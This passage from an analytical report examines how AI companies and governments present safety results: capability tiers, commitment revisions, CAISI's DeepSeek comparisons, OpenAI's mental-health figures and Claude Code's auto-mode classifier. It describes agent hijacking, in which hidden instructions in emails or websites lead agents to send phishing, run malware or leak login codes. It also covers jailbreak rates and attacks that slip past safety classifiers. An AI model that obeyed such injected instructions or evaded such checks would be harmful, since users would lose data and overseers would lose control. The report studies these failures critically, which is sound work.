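Stein-Perlman makes a similar criticism of Google DeepMind, which reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing its scores with people's. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones mattered to its decision. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but Sonnet 4 could still be dangerous.

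Stein-Perlman calls Anthropic's thresholds for the uplift trial and for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons "absurd". To reach the threshold on the question set, the model had to match or beat experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33, which Anthropic described as well below the threshold of concern. Since the test was meant to represent a novice with AI help, such a novice could outperform experts on half the questions without reaching the threshold.

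None of the three companies replied in the comments on the post. One reader defended the high thresholds, arguing that current tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as long-term memory, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use. That is a reason to be cautious about high scores, but it doesn't establish where a company should set its threshold.

Anthropic later explained more of its reasoning in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which acknowledges that written trials are "imperfect proxies" but argues that they make it plausible that AI could help a non-expert attacker more than the internet could. It also discloses an earlier laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The participants without Claude did surprisingly well, so Anthropic thought hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than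 many experts believed. Anthropic's 2026 risk reports also argue for each rating.

### Two opposite misreadings

OpenAI's tiers describe a model's capabilities, but some outsiders treat them as measurements of danger. Fortune (2025) described the levels as "high risk" and "critical risk", and in August 2026 SiliconANGLE wrote that the framework contains a "rating system for AI risks". OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from it. The risk to the public also depends on the safeguards and on who has access. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest tier and, in the same announcement, judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release.

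This misreading is documented but fairly mild. OpenAI chooses its thresholds because crossing them could increase the risk of severe harm, so a higher tier is a reason for concern. Other reports were worded more carefully. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) kept the phrase "cannot rule out", and Fortune (2026) used OpenAI's term "critical cybersecurity capability threshold" after the September announcement.

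Anthropic's change in the meaning of "ASL" also caused confusion. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said the company was treating Opus 4 as "an ASL-3 model", and noted that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that ASLs now corresponded to safety measures. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* correctly explained that Opus 4 had not technically passed the threshold.

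The opposite misreading is to treat a lower tier as proof that a model is safe. OpenAI says any one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. Stein-Perlman cites cybersecurity tests on which Meta's model scored 5% when Meta ran them and 100% when other researchers used better methods. Google DeepMind raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

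OpenAI comes close to this misreading. Its 2025 framework says the limitations of its models had given it confidence that they "were safe to deploy" in the areas it tracks. That inference is reasonable for those areas and for harms on that scale, if the tests are good. But it doesn't support a general claim that the models were safe, because a model far below High can still give dangerous advice to individual users.

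Companies can also clear a model by comparing it with another one. In July 2026, Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison saves work, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to Opus 5.

### Why tiers don't compare

A model's tier depends on whose framework the developer uses and on the baseline in that framework.

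| Threshold | Who would benefit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High for biological and chemical weapons | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 in May 2025 | People with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2023 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons in July 2026 | Well-resourced teams | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High for AI self-improvement | OpenAI's researchers | The same researchers in 2024 |

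ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so help that a chatbot could give in 2023 would count towards OpenAI's High threshold, but Anthropic could treat it as part of the baseline for ASL-3.

Some tiers in one company's policy have no counterpart in another's. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. A buyer therefore can't tell which model is better at hacking from the fact that OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cybersecurity and no Claude model has such a rating.

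Companies also change their own thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, the threshold for novel weapons was the ability to significantly help attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the threshold covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model had to be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The July version required less damage but more capability, so a model could meet either version without meeting the other.

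The change to the automated R&D threshold was subtler. One way for a model to meet it is to double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic compared the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI. In July, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace without such help. Suppose that the fastest sustained pace was 10 units a year, and that progress would have slowed to 6 without AI but reached 12 with it. That would meet the threshold under the April wording, because 12 is twice 6, but not under the July wording, because 12 is less than twice 10. Anthropic explained that if overall progress were steady or slowing, it would have less reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

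The new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the assessment date used in Anthropic's August risk report. Comparing that report's conclusion with an earlier one therefore also requires comparing the definitions.

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic revised the policy partly because the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold. Under those rules, reaching one could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and no longer specifies a sequence of future ASLs, but it kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

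The safeguards that a tier triggers can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Even with these conditions, the same tier could require weaker protection after such a release.

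### What the frameworks commit companies to

A tier is informative only if the company has to act on it. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined whether the wording of OpenAI's framework allows, encourages, requests or demands particular actions. They compared its coverage with 24 categories of risk in an MIT database. The framework requests evaluation of some risks in only three categories, and requests research in another three. Evaluation is optional in the remaining 18, which include discrimination, fraud and misinformation.

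Coggins and colleagues conclude that the framework requires nothing of OpenAI, because the chief executive can reject the internal safety group's recommendations or make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees those decisions. Part of the conclusion would apply to any voluntary document, since none can force a company to comply, and OpenAI does state in the framework that High models must have safeguards before release. The finding about coverage is more useful to a buyer, because it shows how many harms a tier leaves out.

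*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) points out that OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't specify how confident it must be that they work.

Readers may also miss changes to these commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's threshold, scope or strength, then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation of the new version would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

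Companies had published explanations for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes. Readers could not have identified 252 of these changes (64%) from the explanations. For 134 of the 252, the company had mentioned the commitment or its general type but not how it changed. If those count as disclosed, the undisclosed share falls to 30%.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not identifiable from the company's explanation |
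|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first version to version 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 |

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Readers could not identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. In one case, Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from the example in a threshold for faster AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

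These counts rest on many judgements about wording. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models' answers agreed least on whether a company had announced a change. On a sample of 50 items, however, coding by two other Claude models put the share of unidentifiable changes at 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%. Zhu treats minor and major changes alike and does not claim that companies meant to hide anything. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for most of its revisions, but not for the large one in the table.

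### How governments use tiers

Officials have repeated the tiers in public warnings. In September 2026, *Preparing for Impact* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, told technology organisations in the country to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks because OpenAI had placed Astra at the "highest cybersecurity risk level". Like SiliconANGLE, ThaiCERT misreported a capability tier as a risk level. Its advice didn't depend on that mistake, because it also described what Astra could do, and organisations have reason to prepare for such abilities whatever safeguards OpenAI applies.

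Lawmakers rely on the frameworks more than on any particular tier. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to the Californian and European requirements. The company therefore demonstrates compliance partly through its own definitions.

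California requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. Zhu points out that a company can meet either duty with a general explanation. Neither duty requires the company to list every commitment it has changed, so a regulator who sees the same tier name in two successive years would have to compare the full texts to check whether the tier's meaning has changed.

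## US government comparisons of Chinese and American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that AI agents running on one of them were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on American models to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST announced this ratio without the American agents' failure rate, so readers of the announcement could not tell how often either group failed.

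### What CAISI tested

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 public and private benchmarks. CAISI built the private benchmarks with universities and federal agencies.

Two of the security findings involve different attackers. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a website. CAISI ran these attacks in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it.

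CAISI also tested how often the models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives. It asked them 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations in English and Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's announcement gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals for any of the security findings.

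### The rates behind the multiples

NIST announced the rates for both Chinese and American models on jailbreaking, but only the ratios between them on hijacking and political narratives. Press accounts of the full report supply some of the missing figures. The table combines NIST's figures with those from Daily Security Review and *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

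| Result | DeepSeek | American models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered malicious requests after a common jailbreak | 94% | 8% | 11.8 | 86 points |
| Hijacked agent tried to send out two-factor login codes | 37% | 4% | 9.3 | 33 points |
| Hijacked agent sent phishing emails | 48% | 0% (leading model) | Undefined | 48 points |
| Repeated misleading narratives in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% | 4–6 | 9–10 points |
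| Repeated misleading narratives in English | 5% | 2–3% | 1.7–2.5 | 2–3 points |

The well-known figure of 12 is an average for R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model. It doesn't match either hijacking row, and the announcement doesn't explain how CAISI calculated it. If CAISI divided one average rate by another, the American models' average must have been about 8% or less, because DeepSeek's could not exceed 100%.

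NIST's figure of "four times as many" misleading narratives from DeepSeek's models as from American ones fits the answers in Chinese better than those in English. In English, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives at roughly twice the American models' rate, a difference of two or three answers in a hundred.

The jailbreaking gap is very large, and others had found R1's weakness before CAISI did. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1 and that all 50 worked.

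### What a small denominator does

When the lower of two rates is close to zero, small changes in it greatly change the ratio. According to Ticong, American models complied with 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. Dividing DeepSeek's 94% by 12% gives about 8, and dividing it by 5% gives about 19, although DeepSeek's model is equally easy to jailbreak in both cases.

Sampling error has the same effect. Suppose that in a hypothetical test with 100 attacks on each agent, attackers hijack the Chinese agent 48 times and the American one 4 times. The ratio is 12 (95% confidence interval about 4.5 to 32), and the difference is 44 percentage points (about 33 to 55). If the American agent had been hijacked twice instead of four times, the ratio would have doubled to 24, while the difference would have grown by only two points. If it had never been hijacked, as in the phishing test, the ratio would be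 undefined.

A large multiple can also make the lower rate look negligible, even though attackers can try again and an agent that reads a company's email may encounter many attacks. The next table uses the rates for stealing login codes and assumes, for simplicity, that attempts are independent.

| Attempts | At least one success against DeepSeek | At least one success against an American model | Ratio |
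|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 4% | 9.3 |
| 10 | 99% | 34% | 3.0 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% | 1.0 |

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. Even so, a company would be taking a considerable risk if it switched to an American model because of the multiple and then let its agents read outside email without further protection.

### Which American models, and in what setup?

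In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, as well as older American ones. Hartford thinks including them would have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models, not just DeepSeek's.

CAISI included one open American model, gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak. But NIST describes the baseline for hijacking as the "evaluated U.S. frontier models" and the baseline for jailbreaking as the "U.S. reference models", and does not list the models in either group. Which models are included could change the comparison a lot. If three American models each fail 4% of the time and DeepSeek's fails 48% of the time, DeepSeek's failure rate is 12 times the American average. Adding a fourth American model that fails 40% of the time raises that average to 13% and cuts the multiple to 3.7.

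The setup also differs between the American and Chinese models. Ticong writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, but that cannot apply to GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a newer Chinese model, CAISI usually accesses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, but downloads the Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. In that assessment's security tests, the American models had their developers' extra filters switched on, while the Chinese models had none, as they would if a customer hosted them without adding any.

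This is a fair comparison for a company choosing between those two options. It is less useful to a company that would add its own filters to a downloaded model. CAISI warns that testing the models through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

The comparison may even make open models look safer against deliberate misuse than they are. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals, so CAISI describes its jailbreak results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse such a model.

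The choice of attacks matters just as much. In an exercise CAISI described in January 2025, its testers gave an agent running on an American model new kinds of malicious task, including sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and frequently got it to comply. The American models' low rates in the DeepSeek evaluation therefore apply to the attacks CAISI used there and might not hold against others.

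### From "12 times" to "dangerous"

Some reports presented the result as a comparison. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) gave the multiple, specified that it applied to DeepSeek's most secure model, and named American frontier models as the baseline. In the same article, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. That is a defensible use of a relative result, because the decision is a choice between suppliers.

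NIST's announcement of CAISI's findings quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that DeepSeek's weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This misreads the findings, because CAISI had tested three DeepSeek models and had no results for other Chinese developers or for French, Korean or Canadian models.

Others generalised from DeepSeek to all Chinese models. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios the evaluation confirmed that Chinese models "are easier to subvert" and compared them to "Huawei on steroids".

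In June 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House to defend CAISI's freedom to publish after reports that officials had told it to stop. He praises CAISI's research on DeepSeek's vulnerabilities for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The evaluation he cites doesn't establish a line between safe and unsafe platforms, which he would need even if he meant that only some Chinese platforms are unsafe. He is more careful about performance, crediting CAISI with showing the "relative capability" of Chinese and American models.

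Headlines varied even within one outlet. TechRepublic's headline on Ticong's article makes a relative claim, "easier to hack than US rivals". A forum post preserves another TechRepublic headline, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, which makes no comparison. The poster drew the opposite conclusion, that a model with fewer refusals deserves "glowing positive praise" because users can adapt it to their needs. According to a story on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the US government "labels DeepSeek a national security risk", but NIST had written that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk".

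The House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a "profound threat" in April 2025, five months before CAISI's evaluation, partly because the company's app sends users' data to China. Whether or not that judgement is right, it did not come from misreading CAISI's ratios.

None of this coverage declares the American models safe, but MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, comes closest. It says that Grok, which CAISI did not test, has produced misinformation and hateful language, and that no studies have shown the same for the four American models in the evaluation. But by Ticong's account, the American models repeated misleading narratives in 2% to 3% of their answers in that same evaluation.

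CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. MeriTalk also reversed the baseline, reporting that the DeepSeek model cost 35% more than the American one. If the American model costs $65 and DeepSeek's costs $100, DeepSeek's costs 54% more.

### Was the comparison political?

Hartford, who makes models without the usual refusals, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford complains that nobody outside CAISI can reproduce results from private benchmarks, and that NIST blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the model on one's own computer, which does not. Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no back doors or spyware. NIST's announcement doesn't claim that CAISI found any, so this point addresses rumours about the evaluation and doesn't affect the hijacking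 and jailbreaking results.

CAISI makes the comparison because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems". The centre now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards among the centre's duties. An evaluator with that duty has an interest in the result, as a company does when it tests its own model.

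In the full evaluation, as quoted by MeriTalk, CAISI wrote that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model". The second disclaimer is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which opens by reporting that DeepSeek lags in performance, cost, security and adoption. People who read only the announcement would have seen Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates" but neither disclaimer.

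The charge of political framing therefore applies more to the announcement than to the tests. Private benchmarks prevent outsiders from checking the results, but, like AILuminate's hidden prompts, they also keep developers from training on the questions. CAISI has since published results that favour DeepSeek, finding in May 2026 that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

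### How the format changed

CAISI's later evaluations rely much less on multiples. In December 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and warned that the censorship scores were not comparable with DeepSeek's because it had expanded the set of questions (CAISI, 2025).

CAISI (2026) led with the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and gave each model's overall score with a 95% confidence interval, 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1260 ± 28 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so CAISI could have announced that GPT-5.5 had 14 times better odds. A lag in months is easier to interpret and less dramatic, but it is still relative. It doesn't measure how dangerous either model is, and it can shrink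 because American progress slows.

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, contains no headline multiple for security. CAISI separates its overall judgement from its test results and from the developer's claims, uses "probably" where it is unsure, and prints error bars on most charts. Its verdict on safeguards and security is "mixed":

- None of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that an automated system adapted to each model, it held out longer than other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.
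- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even after a jailbreak. It never refused in 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software.
- It answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did.

GLM-5.2 had no failures on the public hijacking attacks, so a ratio based only on those attacks would have put its risk at zero times that of any model that failed at least once. The adapted attacks led to a different ranking. The GLM-5.2 result also weakens the claim that the DeepSeek evaluation showed that Chinese models in general are easy to subvert.

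Companies make these comparisons too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They give rates instead of a multiple, which can't be calculated when Claude's rate is zero. That zero applies only to the techniques they tried, but readers could easily misread it as proof that nobody can jailbreak Claude.

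### What the British institute will and won't conclude

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, worked with CAISI on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment found that Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target in 0 of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20.

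UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They add that the simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and deliberately included a route for the attacker. The result is therefore not evidence that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

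UK AISI and CAISI call the findings preliminary and explain that Kimi K3's overall cyber score has a wide interval because it comes from a single benchmark. On that benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later, and the institutes don't explain the difference.

They also switched off the American developers' extra filters for these tests, to measure the models' full capabilities. CAISI left such filters on in its security tests of GLM-5.2. The 20 successes out of 41 therefore come from American models that the public cannot use, while the refusal and hijacking rates in the GLM-5.2 assessment come from the versions customers get.

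## "Fewer than before" and "zero" in product announcements

AI companies also put relative results in their product announcements, which reach users and buyers who may never read a system card. Some companies report that a new version fails less often than the last one, and others report that a product never failed in a test. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a prominent example, along with many of the figures needed to check it.

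### OpenAI's 65% to 80%

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved how ChatGPT's default model handles conversations involving psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour had become 65% to 80% less common.

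OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT fell short in real conversations. It ran the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations in each area and scored the answers automatically. It also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses.

| Area | Reduction in real conversations | Failures on hard test cases | Reduction on hard test cases | Reduction according to clinicians |
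|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

The headline range matches the estimates from real conversations. Those estimates and the automated tests use the version of GPT-5 released on August 15 as the baseline, but the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The smaller reductions in the last column could therefore mean that the clinicians were stricter or that GPT-4o was a better baseline. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

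The reported percentage depends on whether a company counts successes or failures. On the suicide test, compliance rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI could truthfully have announced a rise of 14 percentage points in compliance, 18% more compliant answers or 61% fewer failures. Whichever figure it chose, 9 of every 100 answers were still non-compliant.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same update's results on two older self-harm tests. Failures fell by 47% (from 12.6% to 6.7%) and 44% (from 19.5% to 11.0%), well below the headline range. A few scores got slightly worse. The new version gave more disallowed answers about extremism, and its hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

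### Why hard test cases don't give the everyday rate

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, because a test that every version passes can't measure progress. It warns in both documents that the error rates do not represent average use. In ordinary conversations about suicide, the failure rate is probably below 9%, but the test can't show how far below.

Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two versions of a model each mishandle 5% of conversations, and their failures are independent. If the developer builds a test entirely from the old version's failures, the old version will fail every case and the new one about 5% of them. The developer would measure a reduction of about 95% even though neither version is better.

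OpenAI says it built these tests around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well. Its selection was less extreme than in the example, since the August version passed 27% of the mental health cases and 77% of the suicide cases. But this effect may partly explain why failures fell by 89% on the mental health test and only 65% in real conversations.

The estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, but OpenAI published them only as reductions, without the failure rates for ordinary use that would matter most. It did give failure rates for the hard tests, but those are a poor guide to ordinary use.

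OpenAI also has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare, before it can judge the responses. Suppose that 500 of every million messages show signs of suicidal thinking, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 450 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

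### From percentages to people

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The next table also converts OpenAI's shares of messages into numbers of messages, based on the 2.5 billion messages people were sending each day by mid-2025.

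| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several of these signs. The message count for suicide is broader than the user count because it includes implicit signs. None of these figures measures how many people ChatGPT harmed.

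To estimate the number of poor responses, a reader would need the failure rate, which OpenAI left out. If a 65% reduction brought the rate for messages about suicide from 10% down to 3.5%, ChatGPT would still give about 44,000 poor responses a day. If it brought the rate from 1% down to 0.35%, the number would be about 4,400.

### How the press reported the reduction

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported the test scores before and after the update as well as the percentage reductions, so readers could see that failures remained. It also correctly named GPT-4o as the clinicians' baseline. But it described the mental health cases only as "psychosis-related prompts", which doesn't convey that OpenAI had picked hard ones.

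Digital Watch, a site about internet policy, used the headline *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. "Up to" leaves out the lower end of the range, which was a 65% reduction for both psychosis and suicide. "Unsafe" is also narrower than OpenAI's measure, which counted any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines, even if it put no one in danger.

The change of wording may have started at OpenAI. A news aggregator's copy of what appears to be OpenAI's summary of the post says "reducing unsafe responses by up to 80%". The addendum blurs the same distinction, giving nearly identical scores for mental health and emotional reliance but describing them as measuring whether the model avoided disallowed content. The headline exaggerates, but it is still a relative claim and doesn't call ChatGPT safe, so it isn't a documented misreading of a relative result as an absolute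 one.

### No successes in 720 attempts

A zero failure rate applies only to the model version and cases tested. In the addendum, the August version of GPT-5 passed every case in a test that used images to ask for help planning attacks, and the October version passed 99.5%.

Anthropic announced a more prominent zero in August 2026. Claude Code, its tool for writing software with an AI agent, can run commands on the user's computer. By default, users previously approved risky actions one at a time. In "auto mode", a classifier (an automatic filter) checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why Anthropic made this the default for most subscribers.

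Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that CAISI calls agent hijacking. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Statisticians have a quick way to interpret such a result, called the rule of three. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

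(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 720 independent attempts, the upper bound is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher than that, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time.

But ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent attacks. If the model responds in nearly the same way each time, the repeats add almost no information, and the effective number of trials is closer to 72 than 720. The effective number is 720 / (1 + 9ρ), where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

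| Correlation between repeats | Effective trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 72 | 4.2% |

A test with no successes can't show which row applies. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could help, because 42 of the 720 attacks on it (5.83%) succeeded in the review mode of Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool. If those successes came from only five scenarios, the repeats were very similar, but if they came from 42 scenarios, the repeats varied a lot.

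The upper bound is the highest success rate that the test could not rule out, and the true rate could be far lower. Testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000. In CAISI's tests, 31 public hijacking attacks all failed against GLM-5.2, which gives an upper bound of about 10%.

Sampling error is also only part of the uncertainty, since the rule of three assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so all the tested models faced attacks designed for another target. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current version. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that, later in August, an outside researcher succeeded against auto mode in a small number of trials.

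### How much did auto mode contribute?

In the heading for the result, Anthropic credits auto mode with reducing the risk of prompt injection. But its models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode. With permission checks switched off and no extra safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or 2 in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts.

Going from two successes to none is weak evidence that auto mode helped. If it had no effect and the attempts were independent, both successes would still fall in the unprotected runs a quarter of the time. The test provides much stronger evidence for OpenAI's review mode, because there was far more room for improvement. That mode cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Claude still did better without its safeguard than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. OpenAI had released a new version of its review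 mode shortly before the announcement, and Anthropic notes that this could change the result.

Zero was the best of several results in the announcement:

| Test | With auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection attempts that succeeded | 0% | 0.09% without safeguards |
| Dangerous commands that got through | 11% | 86% when people reviewed them |
| Synthetic attacks that the classifier missed | 7% | 12% before Anthropic improved it |
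| Flagged sessions with serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 2.4% | 6.3% with manual approval |

The second row comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, and auto mode blocked 937. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work. Auto mode did far better, but it still let 116 dangerous commands through.

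Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote the synthetic attacks in the third row. It shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, so the fall from 12% to 7% partly reflects attacks Anthropic had already seen. But in a set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use.

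The last row covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, from customers who agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so its rates don't apply to all sessions. The comparison could also be unfair if people use auto mode for different work, or if the system flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

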